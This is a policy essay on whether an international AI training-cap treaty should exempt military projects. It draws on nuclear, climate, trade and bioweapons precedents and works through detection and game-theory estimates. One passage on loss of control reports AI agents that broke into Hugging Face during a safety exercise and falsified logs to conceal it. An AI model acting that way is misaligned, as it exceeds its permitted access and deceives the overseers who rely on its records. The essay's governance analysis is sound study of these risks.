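MIRI researchers wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this could change as governments recognized the strategic importance of superintelligence. They present no direct evidence, though a well-kept secret would leave little. Their view is still reasonable because private companies owned most of the known large clusters and had most of the expertise. The researchers advise governments not to build covert data centers now, and to start mapping foreign clusters before any treaty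 takes effect. The AI Futures estimate supports early mapping, since it assumes that China starts diverting chips a year in advance.

The search would also take time. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents by the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the smallest ones, although their treaty text requires states to locate and register all of them within 120 days.

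Better algorithms would shrink the cluster that inspectors need to find. Suppose a project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today to train a certain model in two months. If the FLOP required fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the project would need about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. In about two years, the cluster would go from a size that is hard to hide to one near the limit of reliable detection.

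The power needed would fall faster, because the chips improve too. Scher and Thiergart put the gain in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. Together, the two trends would cut the power for the same result by a factor of 4.8 each year:

150 MW ÷ 4.8³ ≈ 1.4 MW after three years.

A site of 1.4 MW is smaller than one of the data centers that Clymer's program missed. The calculation assumes that the state has the newest chips and that both trends continue, although the treaty is meant to stop the trend in algorithms.

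Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. After a similar jump, inspectors who had planned for a gradual decline would suddenly have to look for much smaller sites. If a defense exemption covered research as well as training, military laboratories could keep making such discoveries, and each one would make the remaining hidden clusters more dangerous.

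*Plan A* limits research but lets the legal stock of chips grow, on the theory that algorithms leak to covert projects and computing power does not. A hidden project would then fall further behind the monitored ones every year, even if nobody found it. Tom Davidson has objected that a large stock of legal chips is "dry tinder," because developers could quickly switch those chips to dangerous work if the deal collapsed.

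The strategy also depends on covert projects being unable to buy many more chips. An exempt military project could buy them openly, so it might keep pace with monitored projects or overtake them.

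## What happened when other treaties exempted military activity?

Older treaties give some idea of how a defense exemption for AI training might work. Governments have exempted submarine fuel from nuclear inspections, some military emissions from climate limits, and security measures from trade rules. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. None of these treaties limited anything quite like a training run, so each comparison is only partial.

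### Submarine fuel and nuclear inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these countries comply by tracking their uranium and plutonium, a system known as safeguards. But the NPT requires safeguards only on material in peaceful activities. A country may therefore take uranium out of inspection to fuel a submarine reactor, because the reactor is military but isn't a weapon.

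Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, sets the conditions for exempting nuclear material from safeguards while a state puts it to military use. The state must tell the agency about the military activity and confirm that it does not break any promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. It must also promise not to make nuclear explosives from the material during the exemption. The state and the agency agree, as far as possible, on how long or in what circumstances the exemption will last. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

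The state alone decides whether to have a naval reactor. The IAEA has a say over timing, procedures and reporting, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity." *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023), which draws on the agency's archives, reports that the drafters chose this deliberately. The IAEA's director general had proposed that its Board of Governors, a group of member states, approve each arrangement. Other negotiators objected that the NPT did not forbid these uses, and that no country should be able to block another's program because it disliked the purpose.

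In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls the exemption in Paragraph 14 a loophole. He worries that inspectors would lose track of enriched uranium while it was in a submarine program, and that a state could divert some of it to a bomb. The exemption sets no limit on the amount or enrichment of the uranium, so it covers even weapon-grade fuel.

The same agreement has a much tighter exemption for small amounts. A country can ask the agency to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, the amount that counts toward the limit is

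weight × enrichment,

and for uranium enriched to less than 20% it is

weight × 5 × enrichment².

About 1.1 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium would use up the whole allowance, as would 80 kilograms of the 5% enriched uranium common in power stations. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its rough measure of the amount needed for a bomb, so the exemption covers far less than a bomb would require. Because the limit applies to all the exempt material in a country at any one time, a state cannot get around it with repeated requests.

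### Who has used paragraph 14

No country had concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement by November 2026, more than fifty years after the model agreement appeared, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Brazil, Australia and South Korea were each negotiating one.

Brazil began its nuclear submarine project in 1979. Its safeguards agreement, shared with Argentina, provides for "special procedures" for naval fuel instead of suspending safeguards, as the model agreement would. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks, and it submitted a proposal in May 2022. Progress since then has been slow, but inspectors have visited the facilities involved, and in September 2024 they tested a way to check the design of a land-based prototype reactor while protecting sensitive information, as the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear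 naval* (2024) describes.

The talks still had no deadline in March 2026. Some IAEA officials favor having Brazil accept an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear development, told BBC News Brasil that he opposes this because Brazil should not negotiate over anything that compromises its defense (*Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão*, Correio Braziliense, 2026). A lack of money has delayed the submarine more than inspectors have. It is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and the navy wants another $194 million a year (Petrov, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, 2026).

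Australia plans to buy and build eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In June 2026 it was still discussing an arrangement with the IAEA, including how to account for nuclear material at the new facilities. Inspectors had already visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 11* (2026). The embassy separately told the IAEA's Board that the three partners have agreed Australia will receive no nuclear material for the submarines until the arrangement is in place.

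South Korea joined the talks in autumn 2026. It plans to make its own submarine fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%. A Foreign Ministry official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States would not provide nuclear material if the consultations with the IAEA went badly.

So fuel suppliers have leverage over Australia and South Korea that paragraph 14 does not give the IAEA. They have much less over Brazil, which mines and enriches its own uranium. The United States and China would be more like Brazil under an AI treaty, at least once China can make enough advanced chips at home.

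Governments also disagree about who should approve an arrangement, a political dispute that the drafters of paragraph 14 tried to keep out of the process but only postponed. At the Board's November 2026 meeting, China's ambassador said that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate with Seoul, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The AUKUS partners have made a partial concession by promising that Australia's arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action." Britain repeated this promise in September and denied that anyone meant to bypass the Board, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). But "appropriate action" could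 mean voting to approve the arrangement or only taking note of it.

The long absence of any arrangement under paragraph 14 is weak evidence that the paragraph restrains anyone, because nuclear submarines are expensive and take decades to build, and few countries want them. The five countries that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers do not need paragraph 14, because the NPT does not require safeguards on their military material. These five include the United States and China, which an AI treaty would have to restrain in particular.

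Paragraph 14 also lifts only the inspections, so a country that made a bomb from exempt submarine fuel would still violate the NPT. The equivalent for AI would be a military data center that inspectors could not enter but where the training cap still applied. Inspectors enforcing that cap would have a harder job than the IAEA. The IAEA can measure uranium when it enters a submarine program and again when it leaves. A chip comes back from a military site in the same condition whatever it has computed, and any model it helped to train stays behind as a file.

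### Underground nuclear tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted a method of testing rather than the armed forces themselves. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing country's borders.

Negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from its fallout, but at the time they could mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors and had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. With underground tests left out of the ban, no inspectors were needed. Each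 government could decide when and how often to test underground and how large a bomb to use, and it did not have to announce the tests. The United States kept some of its tests secret.

The totals below come from annual figures that Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Countries and type of test | To the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
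|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain: atmospheric or underwater | 457 | 0 |
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain: underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| France and China: atmospheric | 4 | 69 |
| France and China: underground | 5 | 177 |

The three original parties obeyed the ban completely but used the exemption heavily, and their testing clearly did not slow much. They averaged about 31 tests a year up to the end of 1963 and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the last of them stopped. This comparison slightly exaggerates the change because they had few bombs in the 1940s and paused testing from November 1958 to September 1961, according to a note to *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. They also never again tested as often as in 1962, when they set off 177 bombs.

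The Soviet Union carried out only two underground nuclear tests before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and 494 afterwards. Its weapons designers had relied almost entirely on methods that the treaty banned, so they learned to use underground testing, which was still allowed.

The treaty stopped most of the fallout from atmospheric tests, which had frightened people around the world, although France and China did not sign and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* reports that many underground tests also vented radioactive material. It adds that nearly all tests were for developing weapons or studying their effects, so the exemption let the arms race continue.

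In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, because estimates of an explosion's size from distant seismic readings were uncertain. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries agreed on better measurements and on-site inspections.

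Verification has since improved, which weakened the original reason for the exemption but did not end the exemption by itself. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2017, an international monitoring network located the explosion to within about seven kilometers, according to Fedchenko. Governments finished negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it. One of them is Russia, which ratified the ban in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

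An AI treaty might similarly allow whatever inspectors cannot find. The MIRI draft already does this to some extent by leaving groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared. If a treaty instead allowed training runs of any size as long as developers spread them over many undeclared sites, developers would have a strong reason to get good at that kind of training, just as Soviet designers had to get good at testing underground.

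The comparison is weaker for a defense exemption based on purpose or ownership. Moving nuclear tests underground kept most of the fallout out of the air, but training a model on a military base does not make it safer.

### Military greenhouse-gas emissions

Armed forces burn a great deal of fuel, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse-gas emissions of richer countries, counted only some of the resulting emissions. At American urging, governments agreed to leave emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter out of national totals. They also left out fuel for international flights and shipping, including some military journeys. Fuel that armed forces burned at home still counted, so the exemption was narrower than critics sometimes describe. Although the United States had pushed for the exemption, it never ratified the Protocol and so was not bound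 by its limits.

The 2015 Paris Agreement has no military exemption, but it lets each country set its own target and doesn't require a separate figure for the armed forces. UN reporting rules include a category for military fuel, but many governments leave it incomplete, and they can merge the numbers with civilian ones to protect secrets. UN reviewers may question a government's methods, but they cannot inspect a base to see how much fuel its aircraft use.

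As a result, nobody knows how much the world's armed forces emit. Stuart Parkinson and Linsey Cottrell, who work for two British research groups, estimated in 2022 that armed forces and their suppliers produced about 5.5% of global emissions (range 3.3% to 7%). They had to extrapolate from a few countries, mainly the United States and members of the European Union. Official reports do include some of these emissions, because those from arms factories usually appear under industry. But researchers cannot reliably separate the military share or tell whether it is falling.

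Climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, whoever emitted it. Inspectors have no similar way to measure all the AI training in the world, so they would depend more on what governments declare. The same unreported percentage would also matter more under an AI treaty, because a single unreported training run could defeat the treaty's purpose, while unreported emissions make global warming slightly worse. If 5.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted were in unreported military data centers, those centers would hold about 1.1 million chips. If each chip worked at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, and a state could use them all together, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in less than a week.

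### The security exception in trade law

Trade agreements offer the best example of outsiders reviewing a government's claim about its own security. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), first signed in 1947, limits tariffs and other barriers to trade. Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in nuclear materials, supplies for armed forces, and "war or other emergency in international relations." The article also lets a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm those interests.

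For decades, governments disagreed about whether anyone else could judge a government's claim that its security required a trade restriction. A dispute panel had to consider the question after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its reasons, and the United States agreed that each government must judge its own security needs.

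In April 2019 the panel rejected that argument. It held that the words "which it considers" let a government judge whether an action is necessary, but not whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel can therefore decide for itself whether there is an emergency in international relations. A government may generally define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its action must have at least a plausible connection to them. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more fully the government must explain those interests.

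Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency and that the transit restrictions could plausibly protect Russian security. The test was lenient, but a government could still fail it. In 2020 another panel, applying the same wording in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar. But it found no plausible link between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts.

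A government can also ignore the ruling. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminum, because they found no emergency of the kind Article XXI requires. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review its security decisions. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked their appointment, so the rulings never took effect.

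A state AGI project would probably pass the WTO panel's 2019 test, because tension between the United States and China might count as an emergency and an advanced model has a plausible connection to defense. A panel would also be too slow, since Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for its ruling and the hypothetical military cluster of 100,000 chips would need about two months to match Grok 4. A ruling after training couldn't be remedied the way a trade ruling can, by removing a tariff, because the government would still have the model. Outside review of a defense exemption would therefore have to happen before training, and the reviewers would need evidence that Article XXI allows governments to withhold.

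### A secret program under a complete ban

Refusing an exemption does not stop a determined government either. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not exempt armed forces. States may keep dangerous microbes only in types and amounts they can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes," such as making vaccines. But the Convention has no inspectors, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose declarations and inspections also cover military sites. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

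The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons program. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that it founded in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian drug enterprise. At its height, the whole program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox.

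In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but had no right to inspect the site. In 1994, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson confirmed their suspicion by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

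The best evidence about the wider program came from insiders such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute and described the work after defecting to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, 17 years after the Convention took effect.

Employees, an accident and foreign suspicion did not quickly expose the Soviet biological weapons program, which is discouraging for people who expect whistleblowers to reveal covert AI training. A data center would be easier to see from outside than a laboratory, but a training run could finish long before anyone defected. Because the Biological Weapons Convention banned such programs completely, the American and British governments could demand that the Soviet one stop once the defector Vladimir Pasechnik described it. If the Convention had exempted military programs, Soviet leaders could have answered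 that the laboratories were legal.

### Quantity limits, reporting and outside review

The table includes the small exemption for nuclear material because it is the only one in the set with a strict limit from the start.

| Exemption or ban | Limit on quantity | Reporting | Outside review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small amounts of nuclear material | 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, weighted by enrichment | State applies to the IAEA | IAEA tracks the total | Leaves far less than a bomb needs |
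| Naval fuel | None | Total quantity and composition | Procedures only; Board's role in dispute | No arrangement yet |
| Underground tests | None at first; 150 kilotons per test from the 1974 agreement | No duty to announce under the 1963 treaty | On-site checks only from 1990 | 1,199 tests by the original parties after 1963 |
| Military emissions | None on the excluded fuel | Incomplete | Reviewers check inventories but not bases | Size uncertain |
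| Trade measures for security | None | State may withhold information | Panels, after the fact | Some claims rejected, but rulings can lack force |
| Biological weapons | No military exemption | No binding declarations | No inspectors | Large secret program |

A limit on quantity seems to help most when it is well below the dangerous amount and inspectors can measure the quantity. The one-kilogram exemption meets both conditions. The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests met neither at first, because a test of that size was still very useful to weapons designers and the two sides could not agree on the measurements. If a treaty exempted a fixed number of military chips, that number would need to be low enough to make frontier training impractical, and inspectors would need a way to count the chips.

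Reporting lets other states see how large an exemption has become, but it does not stop a state from using it. Neither paragraph 14 nor the treatment of military fuel in climate agreements sets a limit, but paragraph 14 is better because the IAEA would know how much uranium it could no longer inspect. For AI, the equivalent would be to report the number of exempt chips, which would give rivals an upper bound on the size of a secret training run.

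Outside review depends on how much access the reviewer has and whether the state will accept the result. The WTO panels had legal authority but little power over the United States, and the IAEA has inspectors but no right to judge a submarine's military purpose. The biological weapons case also suggests that having inspectors may matter more than having no exemption. That treaty was a complete ban without inspectors, and it gave other countries less protection than the nuclear rules, which have a small exemption but also a limit that the IAEA can check.

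## Would any exemption defeat the limits?

There is a simple argument that any defense exemption would make a training cap useless. It has four steps:

1. The danger comes from the largest training run anywhere in the world.
2. A defense exemption permits at least one run above the cap.
3. Rivals who cannot see inside the exempt sites assume the worst and start runs of their own.
4. The largest run therefore keeps growing, and the cap fails.

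The argument that any exemption would defeat the limits is strongest if the main fear is that people will lose control of AI. Its strength also depends on how much the exemption covers and on what each state thinks it would lose if another state built AGI first.

### Does the largest run decide the risk?

Scher and colleagues argue that an AI that escaped human control in a military data center could do as much harm as one that escaped from a company, however careful other countries had been. They say states must prevent even a single case, and they compare one superintelligence built outside the agreement to a large nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has lasted for decades even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired bombs.

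Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Smallpox is the usual example, since it could have returned from any one country that failed to eradicate it. Under a training treaty, every exempt state is another possible weak link. Suppose each has a 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, and these chances are independent. The 10% is only an illustration. With n exempt states, the chance of at least one failure is

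1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which comes to 19% for two states and 41% for five.

A military project might have better guards and more isolated networks than a company. This security protects a model from thieves and might contain a weak system, but it does not make the model pursue the goals its developers intended. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Those agents were far from superintelligent, but a defense ministry that trained similar agents could have the same kind of accident.

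If the main fear is misuse by criminals or terrorists, the size of the largest training run matters less than who can use the model. Companies sell access to millions of people, and some publish their models' weights. A defense ministry would probably keep its model on closed networks. A treaty that limited only companies' training would then remove much of the danger, though a spy could still steal the military model and the government could misuse it.

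A civilian cap would also help with commercial racing, where companies skip safety tests because a competitor is about to release a product. Companies own most of the known large clusters, so the cap would cover most of the frontier training known today.

That coverage might not last, because defense contracts would become the only legal way to train frontier models. Companies with idle chips and researchers who wanted to work on the largest models would have a strong reason to seek those contracts, and the defense ministry could hire both for less than it can now. An exemption would therefore become more valuable as more of the civilian industry accepted the cap.

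People who mainly fear concentrated power have the most reason to oppose a defense exemption. Scher and colleagues warn that if a company built superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. An exempt military project could leave just as few officials in control. Because the treaty would also have stopped every civilian competitor, capping only companies could make this danger worse than it would be with no treaty.

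### Could an exemption be small enough to be harmless?

An exemption from the cap allows training runs above it. An exemption from inspections alone leaves the cap in force, but rivals cannot tell whether the exempt project is complying, so this exemption would cause nearly as much suspicion as the first.

A state might also have an exemption and never use it, as has happened so far with naval fuel. That is less likely here, because the American and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI.

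Drafters could limit the exemption to a fixed number of chips, much as the nuclear rules limit exempt material to small amounts. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 32 chips would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year. A smaller allowance would keep each year's training under the cap, but it wouldn't cover most of what armed forces want computers for. With 1,000 chips, a ministry could pass the cap in 12 days but would need 16 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. That exemption would let the state break the cap but leave it far from the frontier, as long as training methods did not improve.

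If methods kept improving, the margin would disappear quickly. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a ministry that waited three years could match Grok 4's capability with the same 1,000 chips in

16 years ÷ 3³ ≈ 7 months.

The allowance would have to shrink by two thirds every year to keep the original margin, and a ministry that had already installed the chips would resist the cuts. A limited exemption is therefore much safer if the treaty's restrictions on research still apply to military laboratories.

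### A toy model of suspicion

A state can react to an exempt run that it only suspects, as the toy model below illustrates with invented numbers. Two states, A and B, each choose either to hold back or to run (train a model above the cap).

| | B holds back | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 for each | 0 for A, 3 for B |
| A runs | 3 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

Each state likes mutual restraint best, so this is a trust dilemma of the kind that Katzke and Futerman describe. Let q be the chance, in A's judgment, that B will run. On average A can then expect

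4 × (1 − q) from holding back, and

3 × (1 − q) + 1 × q from running.

Holding back is better when 4 × (1 − q) is larger than 3 × (1 − q) + q, which simplifies to

q < ½.

The same calculation applies to B, so each state does better by holding back only while it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to run. If A thinks B is 40% likely to run, holding back is worth 2.4 to A and running is worth 2.2. At 60%, those values are 1.6 and 1.8. A moderate rise in suspicion therefore changes A's decision, even though A still prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome.

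Inspections help by lowering q. Suppose A starts with a suspicion of 60%, and inspectors would find a run, if there were one, 80% of the time. If they look and find nothing, A should revise its suspicion to

(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.23.

This is well below one half, so A holds back. If a defense exemption keeps the inspectors out, A's suspicion stays at 60% and A runs.

The inspections do not have to be perfect. If a state's initial suspicion of its rival is 60%, restraint is the better choice as long as inspectors have more than a one-third chance of detecting a run. They would have to catch about 89% of runs if the initial suspicion were 90%. An exemption therefore does the most damage between states that already distrust each other, because they need inspections most.

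Suspicion can also grow without new evidence about the other side's plans. State A may believe that state B does not want to exceed the training limits. But A also knows that B cannot see inside A's military sites and might exceed the limits out of fear. That gives A the same reason to exceed them as it would have if B were ambitious.

The result is sensitive to the payoff for running alone. If that payoff is 3.5 instead of 3, restraint is the better choice only while q is below one third. If it is above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and reassurance no longer helps. Inspections could then help only if they exposed a run early enough for the other state to stop or punish it. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes President Trump telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins." If he meant this literally, his payoff for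 running alone may be above 4.

### Would rivals copy what they cannot see?

Real governments have more choices and more information than in the toy model. Still, Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to each assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. They also expect leaders to weigh the danger of a secret foreign project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

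There is some precedent for this. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons program, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the United States had really ended its own. They had no way to check, and the belief made it easier to justify their work.

Outsiders may not be able to read the rules for exempt work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defense and national security because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents. Researchers who find no published rule cannot tell whether a secret one exists. A rival government would have the same difficulty judging how a defense ministry limited its own training.

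But states do not always copy a rival's program. China kept no more than a few hundred nuclear warheads for decades, while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands each. Chinese leaders apparently thought a small number was enough to deter an attack. They might not think the same about AI, because nobody knows whether a country with a weaker model could deter one with a much stronger model. Most other countries could not afford to copy an American or Chinese AGI project, so they would have to rely on an ally, complain or leave the treaty.

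Intelligence agencies might also reassure a government without any inspection. If American spies had a good source inside a Chinese laboratory, the United States could hold back even if inspectors couldn't enter. As Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, an alarmed government might sabotage the foreign project instead of starting its own.

Even if both powers used the exemption, the treaty could still slow AI development for a while. Two military clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents would each be about a tenth the size of Colossus 2, which xAI built with no such treaty in force. If companies had to stop training above the cap, the largest run in the world might get smaller at first. But each government would compare its cluster with its estimate of the other's, and a full exemption would let either expand without limit. The cap would therefore probably fail to limit the largest run, though it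 might still limit companies.

### A draft treaty that binds armed forces

The MIRI draft prohibits large runs by anyone, but its central rule does not mention armed forces. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, explicitly covers military use. It proposes that states prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold, which would start at 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's cap. A separate clause would ban AGI and superintelligence for civilian or military purposes, regardless of how much computing power they use.

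In a dispute, a government could not easily claim that the negotiators had tacitly left defense to each state, because the text mentions defense twice. The second clause would also cover a military project that reached AGI with a training run below the threshold, though inspectors would need to agree on what counts as AGI.

Miotti's ban on possession and use would restrict armed forces more than the MIRI draft would. Many of the commercial models governments already use were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, but a defense ministry under Miotti's treaty would have to delete or return them.

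The draft has weaknesses that would matter for a state project. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. A government could argue that a training run in those formats contained almost no FLOP under the treaty's definition. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, and they would only promise to negotiate a procedure for outside investigators. A state that suspected illegal AI development would report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action.

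Miotti also included a right to withdraw, on six months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened a country's supreme interests. Such clauses are common in arms control treaties. A government that urgently wanted a military AGI project could use this clause instead of an exemption. The notice would give its rivals time to respond, whereas they might get no warning under an exemption.

### One exempt project for everyone

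Miotti's draft treaty binds every state, but he has also argued for one international body that could go above the cap. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure laboratory, jointly owned by many countries, with a monopoly on advanced AI development. Its members would forbid everyone else to train above a set threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommends the same consortium together with the global cap.

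MAGIC would start with models of about GPT-4's level. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 21 times as much compute to train as the suggested threshold, so the laboratory would use its exemption from the beginning. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe designs that matched existing models. They would make the models more capable only after succeeding, and slowly, and they would stop if they could not prove safety. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore, cutting its systems off from the internet and dividing up the work so that few people knew all of it.

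Joint ownership reduces the suspicion in the toy model much more than a national exemption does. If American and Chinese scientists worked in the same laboratory, neither government would have to guess what the other was training there. The secrecy rules would limit this benefit, because a scientist who saw only one part of the work could not confirm what the rest involved. Countries outside the consortium would have even less reason to trust it. The members would also need to agree on who controls a finished model and what happens if the host country seizes the building.

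MAGIC does not remove the danger of losing control. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that includes an international laboratory. If training runs slightly above the cap are safe, governments will want to do them for their own important projects, and if they may not be safe, MAGIC should not do them either. A rule with no exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that lets a single group do something too dangerous for everyone else.

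Hausenloy and colleagues could reply that a laboratory with no competitors can build the model more carefully because it can wait for years, unlike a company or an army in a race. This is a good reply as long as the monopoly lasts and the members are patient. They acknowledge that the laboratory could still increase the danger if its researchers found methods that get more capability from small models, since anyone who obtained those methods could apply them to much larger ones. They also set aside the hardest question, which is whether governments would accept such a monopoly.

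### Exceptions that a rival can veto

Scher and colleagues allow smaller exceptions. Under Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body can authorize supervised training runs above the cap. The body's director-general decides which activities are safe enough. The United States and China appoint the director-general together, can recall them, and can each veto a decision.

The suspicion in the toy model could grow only a little, because China would know about an American training run before it began and could refuse to allow it.

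It is less clear how the director-general could decide that a run was safe, since nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. A model trained only on medical scans or road traffic probably won't learn to do AI research, so it is reasonable to approve such runs. Nobody could give the same assurance about a general-purpose model for a defense ministry.

The vetoes protect the two powers from each other, but they don't protect anyone else. If both governments wanted a military run, each could approve the other's. Other countries could join discussions if the council invited them, but they would have no vote. The technical body would still supervise the runs and reveal them to both sides, but the largest run in the world would be above the cap.

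Scher and colleagues also might accept something like MAGIC at the end of the halt. They say states might lift the restrictions once several conditions hold, possibly including a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. They would first want researchers to have years of success with alignment problems, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would let the joint laboratory start immediately.

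### The case for exempting defense

*International governance of civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a treaty system for civilian AI only. An international organization would certify countries whose rules for AI developers met minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse imports made with uncertified countries' AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The paper borrows some of this design from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for airlines under a treaty that excludes military aircraft.

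A civilian-only rule works well in aviation because an unsafe bomber endangers its crew and the people below but does not make airliners elsewhere less safe. The rule suits AI harms that are similarly contained, such as those from a company's faulty medical system. Trade restrictions would have little effect on a military model, because an army that trains a model for its own use has nothing to export. So the proposal is sensible as a system of product standards, but it would not be enough to stop a state AGI project.

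The main argument for an exemption is that powerful states may refuse to sign without one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early proposal for an international AI organization, predicted that states would want to keep their autonomy over weapons and some kinds of data mining, which it classed as national security matters. It suggested starting with a forum for policy debate and adding binding rules later. The Mapping study found clauses similar to the EU's military exclusion in many of its 20 jurisdictions, which shows that governments routinely ask for them. Scher and colleagues themselves expect major powers to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

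A treaty cannot restrain the United States or China if they will not sign it, so a treaty that exempts defense could be better than none. It could also create the chip registers and trained inspectors that a later, stricter treaty would need. But each year the exemption lasted, more military laboratories would open, and their staff and contractors would have a reason to keep it. The usefulness of such a treaty as a first step therefore depends on how close the armed forces are to a dangerous model when it starts.

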